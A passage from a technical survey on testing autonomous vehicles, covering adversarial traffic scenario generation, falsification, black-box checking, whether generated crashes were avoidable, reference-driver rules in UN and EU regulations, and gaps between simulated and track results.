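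Zeng and colleagues also note that every scene in their main experiments has one attacker, that the data lack traffic signals and reversing vehicles, and that the tests cover planners that receive other vehicles' positions directly but not systems that work from camera images. Their method fixes the attacker's path before the planner runs, and they leave attacks that adapt to the planner for future work. The attacker therefore moves realistically but, unlike Qin and colleagues' agents, cannot respond to the planner. It may no longer pose a threat to a new version of the planner with different timing.

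## What each approach must know about the system under test

Zeng and colleagues' method requires no information about the planner, but its attackers cannot respond to the planner. The other approaches require more, such as a model or a simulator, and provide different guarantees in return.

| Approach | Model of the system | Knowledge of its controller | What the tester observes | Repeatable or resettable runs | Written by hand | Guarantee |
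|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis from a fault model | none | none, but assumes it is correct apart from the fault | every signal in the specification | not needed | LTL specification, fault model | exposes every fault in the model, given enough time |
| Synthesis of obstacles and agents | every move open to the system | none | the system's state at each step | not needed | both objectives, list of moves the tester can block | every successful run meets the test objective, and a correct system can succeed |
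| Model checking | full model, including the environment | complete decision rule | nothing during the check | only to replay a counterexample | models, specification | a proof about the model, or a violating run of it |
| Falsification | working simulator | none | signals in the STL formula | repeatable; some methods restart in mid-run | formula, ranges and shapes of inputs | a violation if the search finds one, otherwise nothing |
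| Calculated continuous tests | equations of motion | none | positions, speeds and other state variables | not needed | barrier functions, limits on the tests | the hardest permitted test at each moment |
| Trained test agents | working simulator | none | the state that the agent's policy reads | resettable for training | formula, ranked constraints | violations carry over to similar starts and systems, if training converged |
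| Edited traffic | vehicle paths and limits on motion | none | nothing until the planner runs | not needed | clauses and their owners | each accepted scene contains an attack and a safe response |

Only model checking needs the controller's decision rule. But at the crossing, most of these approaches can miss the interruption counter, for different reasons. An engineer may leave the counter out of the fault model or the checked model. Obstacles cannot force five interruptions on a correct vehicle. Robustness does not change as the count rises, and an agent that reads only positions cannot tell the fifth interruption from the first.

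### Where the assumptions fail

A tester who places obstacles relies on a model of the system's moves, which may lack a transition that the system can make. If the real robot in the 15-cell grid can step diagonally round the end of a wall, from (2,3) to (1,4), it can reach the right goal without visiting a marked cell. The tester can see from the trace that the robot did not meet the test objective, so the test is wasted but does not lead to a false conclusion. It is worse if the model includes a move that the robot cannot make, because the algorithm may leave open only a route that depends on that move, and a correct robot then fails the test.

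Graebener and colleagues also assume that the system sees which moves are blocked before it chooses one. If a robot detects a closed door only after it has started to walk through the doorway, it may hit the door even though its decision was reasonable. The collision is then evidence about sensor range and timing, which the model leaves out.

Synthesis from a fault model does not need such a model of moves, but an engineer has to describe the fault. Bloem and colleagues justify simple fault models partly by the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests that detect simple faults also tend to detect complex ones. The hypothesis is least convincing for faults that depend on hidden memory, such as the interruption counter fault that the testers for stuck outputs miss.

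The weak point of model checking is its model of the controller. Bloem and colleagues mention third-party components that come without code or a detailed model. If an engineer guesses how such a component behaves, the proof applies to the guessed behaviour and may not hold for the real component.

Falsification runs the real program instead of a copy, but it needs a simulator that behaves the same way each time. Some simulators do not, for instance because they process physics and sensor data in parallel and the order varies. In the car benchmark, even full throttle breaks the speed limit by only 0.2, so a variation of one unit in peak speed between identical runs could mislead the search, and an engineer who replayed the violation might see a pass. Adaptive stress testing depends even more on repeatable runs, because it returns to an earlier point by replaying random seeds.

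Many falsification tools also assume that the tester can choose the system's inputs freely. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) point out that this assumption suits a simple numerical signal but not a camera image, which depends on where the vehicle has already driven. They therefore treat the whole environment as the input. Their method changes the environment a little at a time and simulates only the part of the run that the change affects. This saves computation but again requires repeatable behaviour, because the reused part of the run must match what the system would do in the changed environment.

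Elimelech and colleagues also note that planning methods that build a run step by step, such as rapidly-exploring random trees, suit safety properties but not missions. These methods check each partial run for a violation, and an unfinished mission is not yet a violation.

The calculated tests rely on the equations of motion. The barrier function for the car is based on a maximum braking rate of 5 m/s², which lets the car stop from 10 m/s within 10 metres. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres. A tester using the original equation would conclude that the car could stop for a pedestrian 11 metres ahead, when no controller could stop it in time on the wet road.

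Trained agents can fail because the controller has hidden memory. Qin and colleagues' theorem about nearby starting states applies to the whole state, including anything the controller remembers. Two runs that begin with identical positions can end differently if the controller has counted four interruptions in one and none in the other. Edited traffic fails most easily when the planner's timing differs from that of the vehicle in the original scene.

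### Black-box checking

A tester can also try to get a model without writing one. In 1999 Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, in *Black Box Checking*, combined model checking with automata learning, in which a program builds a finite-state machine from a system's responses to chosen inputs. The tester needs no model at the start, and repeats these steps:

1. **Learn.** Run input sequences on the system and build the smallest machine that explains the responses so far.
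2. **Check.** Use a model checker to compare this machine with the specification.
3. **Test.** If the checker returns a counterexample, run it on the real system. If the system also violates the specification, the search has succeeded.
4. **Refine.** If the system behaves differently from the prediction, use the difference to improve the machine. If the checker found no counterexample, look for a difference by running further tests.

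The method assumes that the tester knows all the possible inputs, can always reset the system to its initial state, and knows an upper limit n on its number of states. It also assumes that the system is deterministic, so the same inputs after a reset always produce the same responses.

### Learning a small version of the crossing

Suppose the vehicle starts in cell 1 and its counter acts after two interruptions instead of five. At each step, the tester places the pedestrian on the kerb (K) or the crossing (C), then sees whether the vehicle waits, enters cell 2 or has already gone. The tester does not know that the controller has six states.

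The learner first tries short sequences. The vehicle waits after K or C alone and enters after KK. After KC it responds to the next input just as it did at the start, so the learner treats these two situations as the same state. Its first machine has three states:

| State | If the pedestrian is on the kerb | If the pedestrian is on the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | wait, go to "one clear look" | wait, stay in "start" |
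| One clear look | enter, go to "gone" | wait, go back to "start" |
| Gone | stay in "gone" | stay in "gone" |

This machine is the two-look rule without the counter, so it passes the safety check. The model checker also returns a counterexample to the mission, the alternating pedestrian, who repeats KC forever. The tester tries this sequence on the real vehicle. The machine predicts that the vehicle will keep waiting, but the vehicle enters the crossing at the fifth step, after KCKCK. The mission does not fail in this run, but the machine is wrong.

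The learner now compares its states using endings of that sequence, such as K, CK and KCK. From the start, KCK makes the vehicle wait three times. After KC, the same three inputs make it enter at the third step, so the start and the point after KC must be different states. Further comparisons produce a machine with all six states. After KCKC, the vehicle reaches a state in which it enters whatever the pedestrian does.

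The model checker now finds that KCKCC violates the safety requirement, without anyone having to suspect a counter. The tester runs this sequence, and the vehicle drives onto the occupied crossing.

Without the mission, the tester would have had only the safety requirement. The first machine would have passed, and the tester would have needed another way to find the difference. Peled and colleagues use a conformance test for this, which compares a known machine with a black box. The test follows every transition of the known machine, tries every further sequence of inputs up to a certain length, and checks which state the system seems to have reached.

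The permitted length depends on how many states the system might have. If the tester allows for at most four (n = 4), every response agrees with the three-state machine, and the method would have wrongly declared the vehicle safe. Allowing for five states adds the sequence KCKCK, which reveals the difference.

### Why a guarantee needs a limit on the number of states

For a machine with l states, a limit of n states and p possible inputs, the cost of the conformance test grows as

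l² × n × p^(n − l + 1)

With the original counter, this version of the crossing has 12 states. Because the first machine has three states and there are two inputs, the last factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the counter acts after 20 interruptions, the vehicle has 42 states and the factor is 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion.

If the tester also checks the mission, a single run of the alternating pedestrian still reveals the larger counter at step 41. The learner can then build the complete machine with fewer than 4,000 further runs, compared with the roughly two million random runs needed on average to cause the collision. This works because the counter affects the mission as well as safety. Checking the mission may not reveal a fault that affects only one rare safety violation.

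Peled and colleagues prove that an exponential amount of testing is unavoidable in the worst case. Their proof uses a machine with n states that works like a combination lock. It reaches its last state only after a particular sequence of n − 1 inputs, and a wrong input sends it back to the start. A tester who stops before trying every combination cannot distinguish a lock with an untried combination from a machine without that last state, because both would have given the same responses.

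Without a known limit on the number of states in an arbitrary black-box system, finite testing cannot show that the system is correct, because it might fail only after a specific input sequence longer than any tested.

The limit also matters for liveness properties. When the model checker returns a loop that should prevent the mission from ever succeeding, the tester cannot repeat it for ever. But a system with at most n states must revisit a state if the tester repeats the loop more than n times. Its behaviour can then keep repeating, so the tester has found a real violation. If the tester does not know n and the system follows the loop r times, the tester can conclude only that the system either violates the property or has more than r states.

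Peled and colleagues call combination locks pathological and show that tests of moderate length find an error in almost all randomly generated machines that contain one. But engineers do not write programs at random, and ordinary features such as counters, retry limits and timeouts can create long chains of states that look alike from outside.

### Finding faults without the guarantee

Black-box checking can still be a good way to find faults when the tester has no reliable limit. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 77 models of network protocols and embedded controllers, with 310 known violations of safety properties. Over 50 repetitions with different random choices, it found 304 of these at least once. A single repetition found 278 (90%) on average.

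Finding a violation usually required learning only a small part of the system. On average, the systems had 210 states, while the learned machines had 17 when they revealed a violation. For one controller with 3,966 states, learned machines with an average of 14 states revealed violations of five of its 17 properties. For the 118 violations in systems that the researchers could learn completely, checking each intermediate machine took on average 3% of the runs needed to learn the whole system first.

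The researchers also compared black-box checking with a tester that used the specification and recorded which input sequences it had tried. Black-box checking found all 48 violations, while the tester found 32 with ten times as many runs. The comparison is favourable to black-box checking because the researchers selected violations that it had found with low to moderate effort.

The choice of systems may also favour it. Earlier researchers had obtained the 47 protocol models by automata learning, so the benchmark lacks any fault that their learning missed. The other 30 models do not have this problem because their structure was known in advance. All 77 were deterministic simulations that the tester could reset instantly. Learning a model of a real SSH (secure remote login) server had taken two days, compared with about 40 seconds in simulation. Learning would be slower still for a robot that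 someone has to carry back to its starting position.

### Adding robustness

Vehicles pose a further problem because their signals are continuous and automata learning needs a finite set of inputs. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, Waga (2020) has the user choose a few input values and divide the outputs into ranges. The tool, FalCAuN, learns a machine over these values and checks it against an STL formula. If the machine satisfies the formula, FalCAuN searches for inputs with low robustness on the real system. Any input that causes a violation there also reveals a difference between the system and the machine.

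Waga tested FalCAuN on the automatic transmission model, using sets of similar formulas with different limits. The throttle could be only 0 or 100 and the brake only 0 or 325, which gave four possible inputs at each step. The table shows the number of formulas for which each method found a violation, averaged over ten attempts. The two versions of black-box checking differ in how they look for mismatches between the learned machine and the system.

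| Requirement | Formulas | FalCAuN, genetic search guided by robustness | FalCAuN, random search | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below a limit | 9 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Speed exceeds a limit in third gear | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Speed stays low early on, or is high shortly afterwards | 9 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| The car stays in a new gear for a minimum time | 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
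| Speed stays below a second limit for a time after being below a first | 36 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |

On the 36 formulas, the genetic version of FalCAuN took 8 minutes and Breach took 36 minutes, because FalCAuN could reuse what it had learned from one formula on the next. On the nine speed limits, the genetic version took 69 minutes and Breach took 12. Robustness contributed less than the comparison with Breach suggests, since random search did as well as genetic search on eight of Waga's 12 sets of formulas.

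The hand-picked inputs probably helped too. Full throttle causes the violation of the speed limit of 120, and FalCAuN had it as one of only two throttle settings, while Breach searched the whole range. But these inputs would miss other faults, for example a failure that occurs only at a throttle setting of 40.

A learned machine was also much less useful for unrelated requirements. Waga checked ten machines learned from the set of 36 formulas against four new formulas. Only five of the model checker's 34 counterexamples were real violations, although the others came close. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, a 2021 follow-up, also checks the learned machine against stricter formulas. These are easier to violate, so the checker can return more runs that might expose errors in the machine.

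Waga does not claim that a system is correct when FalCAuN finds no violation. The limit on the number of states does not hold in most applications of this kind, so a pass means only that the search found no violation and no remaining difference between the machine and the system.

### Combining synthesis with falsification

Black-box checking tries to learn the missing model. Another option is to use a model only for the part of the problem that engineers understand well, and a simulator for the rest. Graebener and colleagues suggest doing this by synthesising the high-level test and then using a falsification tool to choose its continuous details.

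At the crossing, synthesis could produce the rule that the pedestrian steps out after each single clear look. Falsification could then vary the pedestrian's walking speed and the car's distance from the crossing. Robustness cannot guide a search towards the fifth interruption, but the discrete strategy would reach it, and the simulator would show whether the car can still brake in time.

The combination needs both a model of the system's moves and a working simulator. The falsification tool can undo what the synthesis guaranteed, for example by making the pedestrian step out too close for any controller to stop the car. So the tester has to restrict the search, for instance by requiring the barrier function to be at least zero when the pedestrian steps out. Graebener and colleagues' experiments stop at the high-level test, so they do not show how well this would work.

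*Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) combines the two methods more closely. It is for systems such as cars, whose motion is fairly simple to model but whose controllers are complex and rely on imperfect sensors. The tester has a model of the car's motion but not of its controller. Synthesis based on the motion model guides the search for disturbances and sensor errors that lead to a safety violation.

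The method covers only controllers whose commands depend solely on the current sensor reading. This excludes the faulty controller at the crossing, whose decisions also depend on its count of interruptions.

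## Whether a test agent may force a failure

A tester with enough control over the surroundings can make almost any system fail. The crossing example has not shown this so far because the tester records positions only at the end of each step. If the pedestrian steps out when the vehicle is in cell 2, the vehicle can drive on before the tester records their positions. On a real road, the pedestrian would have walked into the car. Suppose instead that the tester checks for a collision after every move, including the pedestrian's.

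A pedestrian can now force a collision with any vehicle that completes its mission by waiting on the kerb until the vehicle is in cell 2 and then stepping out. This works because every vehicle must pass through cell 2 to reach cell 4. The test therefore fails every working vehicle, but it finds no collision with a vehicle that has broken down and never moves.

Two rules for the pedestrian make the test passable:

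- The pedestrian never steps onto the crossing while the vehicle is in cell 2.
- The pedestrian never stays on the crossing for ever.

The simple correct controller now succeeds against every pedestrian who obeys the rules. It waits in cell 1 until the crossing is clear and then enters cell 2, and the pedestrian has to stay on the kerb until the vehicle has left. The faulty controller still fails, because the pedestrian in the twelve-step run obeys both rules. That pedestrian steps onto the crossing only when it is empty, and the vehicle then drives into them.

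The faulty controller's collision is an avoidable failure, which means some correct system could have prevented it in the same test environment. A correct system must complete its mission as well as stay safe. If safety were the only requirement, a vehicle that never moves would count as correct, and every collision at the crossing would then count as avoidable.

### Three positions on the tester's role

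In fully adversarial testing, the test agent may do anything that leads to a violation. One argument for this is that real people break rules. Pedestrians sometimes step in front of moving cars, and a vehicle tested only with considerate pedestrians may react badly when someone does this.

Worst cases also show how much margin a system has. The car in the earlier braking example needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s if it reacts instantly. A tester can let the pedestrian step out closer and closer to the car until it fails. If the first collision comes at 13 metres, slow perception or weak braking has added 3 metres to the car's stopping distance. Even an unavoidable collision is informative. With a pedestrian 8 metres ahead, a car that brakes at once hits at 4.5 m/s, while one that never brakes hits at 10 m/s.

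In cooperative testing, the tester relies on the system's help to reach a rare state. Sankur and colleagues' guided search works this way. The best argument for cooperation is that some faults, like the one behind the five interruptions, lie in states that no tester can force the system into. But a run is inconclusive if the system doesn't cooperate.

Graebener and colleagues' approach is semi-cooperative. The tester relies on the system only to pursue its own goal, and keeps the test passable, as assumptions A1 to A4 require. The main advantage is that engineers can interpret a failure. If the model of the system's moves is right, a correct system would have passed, so the engineers know there is something to fix. The drawback is that the assumptions exclude some real dangers, such as a pedestrian who steps in front of a car that can no longer stop.

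The semi-cooperative position is the most convincing for a pass-or-fail verdict, because a test that every working vehicle fails cannot separate good vehicles from bad ones. Adversarial tests are more useful when the result is a measurement, such as the distance at which a car starts to fail or its speed on impact. The tester can cooperate in either kind of test, since cooperation concerns how the tester reaches a state, not what counts as a failure there.

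### Why LTL cannot say that a path remains

The two rules at the crossing are easy to write in LTL; the second is G F (pedestrian on kerb). But the general assumption behind them, that a path to the goal always remains, is much harder to express.

One possible pedestrian never leaves the kerb. Another stays there until the vehicle reaches cell 1, then steps onto the crossing and never leaves it. The vehicle can reach cell 4 only with the first pedestrian. But if the vehicle never leaves cell 0, both pedestrians produce the same run, with the vehicle in cell 0 and the pedestrian on the kerb for ever.

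The two pedestrians differ only in what they would have done if the vehicle had moved. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, so every formula has the same value for both pedestrians, and none can be true exactly when a path remains.

Branching-time logics can express this difference because they describe the whole tree of possible runs. In computation tree logic (CTL), the assumption is AG EF (vehicle at 4), which means that from every state the vehicle can reach, some continuation leads to cell 4. The tester has to check this formula over everything the vehicle could do against one particular pedestrian.

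To use LTL tools, an engineer has to replace the general assumption with specific rules, which may suit only some vehicles. For example, G F (pedestrian on kerb) is enough for the simple correct controller but not for a vehicle that requires two clear looks. Graebener and colleagues avoid this problem by using feasibility constraints that check for an open path in a graph.

### Finding a way out after the attack

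In continuous traffic, engineers can rarely write a few rules that guarantee the vehicle under test is able to pass. They usually generate a dangerous scene first and then check whether the vehicle could have escaped it.

The most direct way to check whether a failure was avoidable is to look for a solution trajectory, a path that would have kept the vehicle safe. Zeng and colleagues call a scene avoidable if such a path exists when the vehicle must keep to its original path until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable, stay on the road, and not touch anyone, except when another vehicle runs into it from behind. They also describe two earlier tools. STRIVE optimises an attack against a planner and then optimises a solution. A2CoST searches for a collision and then for a way to avoid it while the attackers' paths stay fixed.

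The program that calculates a solution trajectory uses the attacker's future path, which a driver would not know. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the check with a response that does not need this knowledge, in which the vehicle simply brakes in its lane after the delay. Braking avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenes from their main comparison, and the hardest braking needed was only 2.0 m/s². This is strong evidence that the scenes were fair, but it also confirms that the default attacks were mild.

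Reachability analysis calculates every position and speed the vehicle could have after a short time, using any steering and braking it is capable of. It removes those that would put the vehicle off the road or in contact with something, then repeats the calculation from the rest. If none remain, the vehicle cannot avoid leaving the road or hitting something. Some generators edit the surrounding traffic to reduce the positions and speeds that remain, which makes the scene difficult for any planner, not just the one under test.

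A solution trajectory proves that a failure was avoidable, but a search that finds none may have missed one. If the reachable set is an over-approximation, an empty set proves that the failure was unavoidable, but a non-empty set may contain only states the vehicle can't reach.

A simple formula is faster but less reliable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collisions, counts one as avoidable if at any instant the vehicle had 5 metres of free space to the side, or a clear distance ahead of more than

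v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres

where v is its speed and a is a deceleration of 6.5 m/s². The formula includes no reaction time. As written, the rule would also count a collision as avoidable because the road was clear long before the other vehicle did anything. The paper itself treats the result as only weak evidence that a scene exposes a weakness the developers could correct.

### Comparing the system with a reference driver

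Regulators often ask what a good human driver could have prevented. UN Regulation 157, from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driving. It divides critical situations into preventable and unpreventable ones according to how a simulated "competent and careful" driver performs when another vehicle cuts in, when a vehicle ahead leaves the lane to reveal a slower one, or when a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

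The regulation describes two such drivers. The first takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Its deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The second anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the risk.

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles instead allow 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s². For a car moving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out, the table shows the stopping distance under each set of assumptions. Regulation 157 doesn't apply its reference driver to pedestrians, but the arithmetic is the same.

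| Assumptions | Delay before braking | Time to full braking | Full deceleration | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reference driver, Regulation 157 | 1.15 s | 0.6 s | 7.6 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| Fully automated vehicle, EU rules | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 6 m/s² | 10.8 m |
| *Teach-to-Crash* | none | none | 6.5 m/s² | 9.2 m, including the 1.5 m margin |

The reference driver covers 11.5 metres before the brakes engage. If the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, this driver hits them at about 9.2 m/s, while the automated vehicle stops with 4 metres to spare. The collision is therefore unavoidable if judged by what the reference driver could do, but avoidable if judged by what the automated vehicle could do. The two standards differ less for vehicles that cut in, because the reference driver starts reacting when the other vehicle has drifted 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, usually before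 it crosses the line.

The reference drivers may not drive like competent and careful people. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both reference drivers on 38 near-crashes in which a vehicle had cut in. The recordings came from a US study of more than 3,000 volunteer drivers. The researchers removed each driver's braking from the recording, kept the car at a constant speed and let the simulated driver take over. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

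| | First reference driver | Second reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first driver crashed in three events that ordinary people had survived. In each, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly, and the simulated driver reacted after a fixed delay, regardless of urgency. The second driver sometimes braked when a vehicle moved slightly within the next lane, and once braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

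The evidence against the first driver is stronger than the evidence against the second. Olleja and colleagues believe that the volunteers in their sample were average drivers or somewhat worse, and two-thirds were under 35. A competent and careful driver should therefore react earlier than they did, so the first driver's late reactions are hard to defend, but some of the second driver's earliness is to be expected. The sample favours the humans because it includes only events in which they avoided a crash by braking, but this probably made little difference, since only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew it were crashes.

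A reference driver can make a failure look unavoidable by reacting later than a person would, or make the system look at fault by reacting earlier than any person could. Regulation 157 allows guidance from either reference driver, and in the three crash events they differ on whether the collision was preventable. Disagreement may also arise because the regulation reduces each situation to a few parameters, so *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares how the reference drivers perform in recorded traffic and in simplified versions of the same scenes.

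### How often generated failures are unavoidable or implausible

Few studies count unavoidable failures. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) sorted generated accidents by whether the vehicle could have avoided them and noted that none of the other generators it discussed made this distinction.

*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) excludes the 141 of its 3,730 simulation runs (just under 4%) that contained unavoidable collisions. The remaining scenes were still hard. In runs where the vehicle took preventive action, it collided 46.8% of the time and had a near miss 33.9% of the time.

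Other generators need more correction. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes one that, before fine-tuning, made cars swerve from the next lane into the side of the vehicle under test, which could not escape. Fine-tuning increased the share of solvable scenes without making the attackers' behaviour less varied. These results don't show how often generated failures are avoidable in general, because each study uses its own generator and its own test of avoidability.

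Whether a scenario is plausible is separate from whether the vehicle can avoid failure. A child could plausibly run out from behind a parked van, and the collision may be unavoidable. The pedestrian who interrupts the faulty controller five times is behaving oddly, but a correct vehicle would have no trouble. A tester who rejected all implausible scenarios would therefore miss the controller's fault, and rejecting all scenarios with unavoidable failures would leave the car's response to the child untested.

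*Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) measures plausibility by the type of impact. An attacker that aimed only to cause a crash produced some collisions that rarely make sense in traffic, such as two cars meeting rear to rear or one rear-ending another at extreme speed. When the researchers based the attacker on recorded human driving, all its collisions fell into natural categories. However, they defined the categories themselves, and an ordinary type of collision can still be unavoidable.

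Likelihood-weighted search, as in Lee and colleagues' aircraft study, favours likely behaviour without excluding unlikely behaviour. However, even a likely failure may be one that no system could prevent.

### Where regulators draw the line

Existing rules specify conditions in which a vehicle must avoid a collision. Under Regulation 157, a lane-keeping system travelling at up to 60 km/h must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in full view at 5 km/h or less. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles add cyclists at up to 15 km/h. For a vehicle that cuts in, the EU sets a minimum time to collision, which is the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. The automated vehicle must avoid the collision if this time is greater than

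v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the maximum deceleration, ρ is the delay before braking and τ is the time to reach full braking. At a difference of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

Outside such limits, the vehicle must still meet some requirements. A lane-keeping system may not switch itself off just because the situation is harder than the regulation describes. If something hides a pedestrian from view, the EU's rules require a fully automated vehicle to cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. Adversarial tests are useful here because they can measure how well the vehicle reduces the harm.

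A duty to reduce harm also needs a limit. Under the braking figures in the EU's rules, a car travelling at 36 km/h needs about 9.2 metres to slow by 20 km/h. If the pedestrian appears 8 metres ahead, the car cannot comply. The rule sets no minimum distance, although it suggests using scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, as guidance.

UN Regulation 185, a new regulation on automated driving systems, will rely less on fixed limits. It covers systems that do all the driving in at least some conditions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026), manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They will do this with a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, instead of a prescribed set of tests.

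The UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved the text in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the countries concerned on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect immediately. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

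The UN is still revising its guidance on what "competent and careful" means. A proposed amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the phrase as a general concept that does not depend on any technology. Manufacturers could use a simulated reference driver, an approach based on the system's behaviour, or both. The proposal doesn't presume that any approach is better, but manufacturers would have to explain their choice. Two manufacturers could therefore classify the same collision with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead differently, and each would have to justify the reaction time and deceleration it used.

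## What a failed or passed test shows about the deployed system

Even if a simulated failure was avoidable, the real vehicle may never produce it. A pass can be just as misleading if the simulated sensors work better than the real ones. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the first error a false alarm, which wastes engineers' time, and the second false confidence, which can put a dangerous vehicle on the road. After reviewing 235 studies, they call for benchmarks that run the same tests in simulation and in reality and report how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

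### Repeating simulated tests on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports such a comparison with a full-size car. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The pedestrian's behaviour has three parameters: the delay before setting off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation. The safety requirement was G (distance > 2.5 m), meaning that the car must always stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian.

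The researchers used VerifAI to run 1,294 simulated cases, of which about 2% violated the requirement. They chose seven to repeat on a test track: two violations, three safe cases close to violations, and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving program, and a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. After about eight people spent half a day setting up, the team completed 23 runs.

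| Verdict in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs based on cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, including one collision, and 93.3% of the runs based on cases that were safe in simulation were also safe. If the simulation result had no bearing on the track result, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. That figure treats the runs as independent, but repeated runs of one case are not fully independent.

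For the exception, the distance in simulation was a poor predictor of the distance on the track. In simulation, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than in one of the two cases chosen as clearly safe. In one track run of the same test, they came within 1.94 metres of each other.

The researchers also re-simulated four track runs with the pedestrian's measured timing. They compared the car's real and simulated paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two runs in position or time. The average distance was between 5 and 11, where one unit is a metre or a second. Under Qin and colleagues' theorem about changed systems, a violation is guaranteed to carry over only if its margin is larger than the mismatch. The two simulated violations had margins of only 0.27 and 0.59 metres, so the simulations were useful for choosing track tests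 but did not prove anything about the car.

### Errors in both directions

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) uses a small model car on indoor tracks to find out where such mismatches come from. It tests two driving programs: an end-to-end neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands, and a modular program that detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path and follows it.

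The researchers tried two set-ups between full simulation and fully real runs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moves but its program receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the program receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows the number of runs that failed, meaning that the car collided with something or left its lane.

| Program and track | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
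|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation wrongly predicted that the end-to-end program would fail on the bend and succeed in the unfamiliar room. It also missed every failure of the modular program. When the researchers gave the modular program the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real track. The fault therefore lay in perception, which the simulated depth sensor had made too easy. The samples are small and the car is a toy compared with Fremont and colleagues', but a change from no failures to failure in every run is hard to attribute to chance.

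*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) provides a third comparison, using drones. It describes a tool that searches for failures when a drone's flight software changes modes. The researchers tried to reproduce six simulated failures on physical drones, where it was safe, and four recurred. In one of these, the drone switched rapidly between landing and following outside commands, and the pilot had to step in to save it. The two that did not recur both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary the drone must not cross, so the simulated geofence was probably inaccurate. The development team had found only one of the tool's failures in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

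A recurring failure may still provide little evidence about perception. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), a real car drove on a test track among virtual vehicles and had a variety of crashes consistent with the simulations. The researchers sent these vehicles' true positions directly to the driving program, so the match between track and simulation is evidence about the program's decisions and the car's motion, but not about its sensors.

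Track time is expensive, so testers also look for cheaper ways to screen out false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in three simulators. This rules out failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but not those caused by errors that all three share, such as an idealised sensor. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) searches recorded real data for scenes that match a formal description of the simulated failure. The tester can then run the system on the sensor data from those scenes. Because a recording cannot react to the system, this method is better suited to testing perception and prediction than to testing a full drive.

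### Tracing a failure to a component

Fremont and colleagues replayed their six unsafe track runs in a tool that displays what Apollo perceived, predicted and planned. They attributed one run to a failure of perception, one to prediction and four to planning. The perception failure occurred in the run with the collision, where Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

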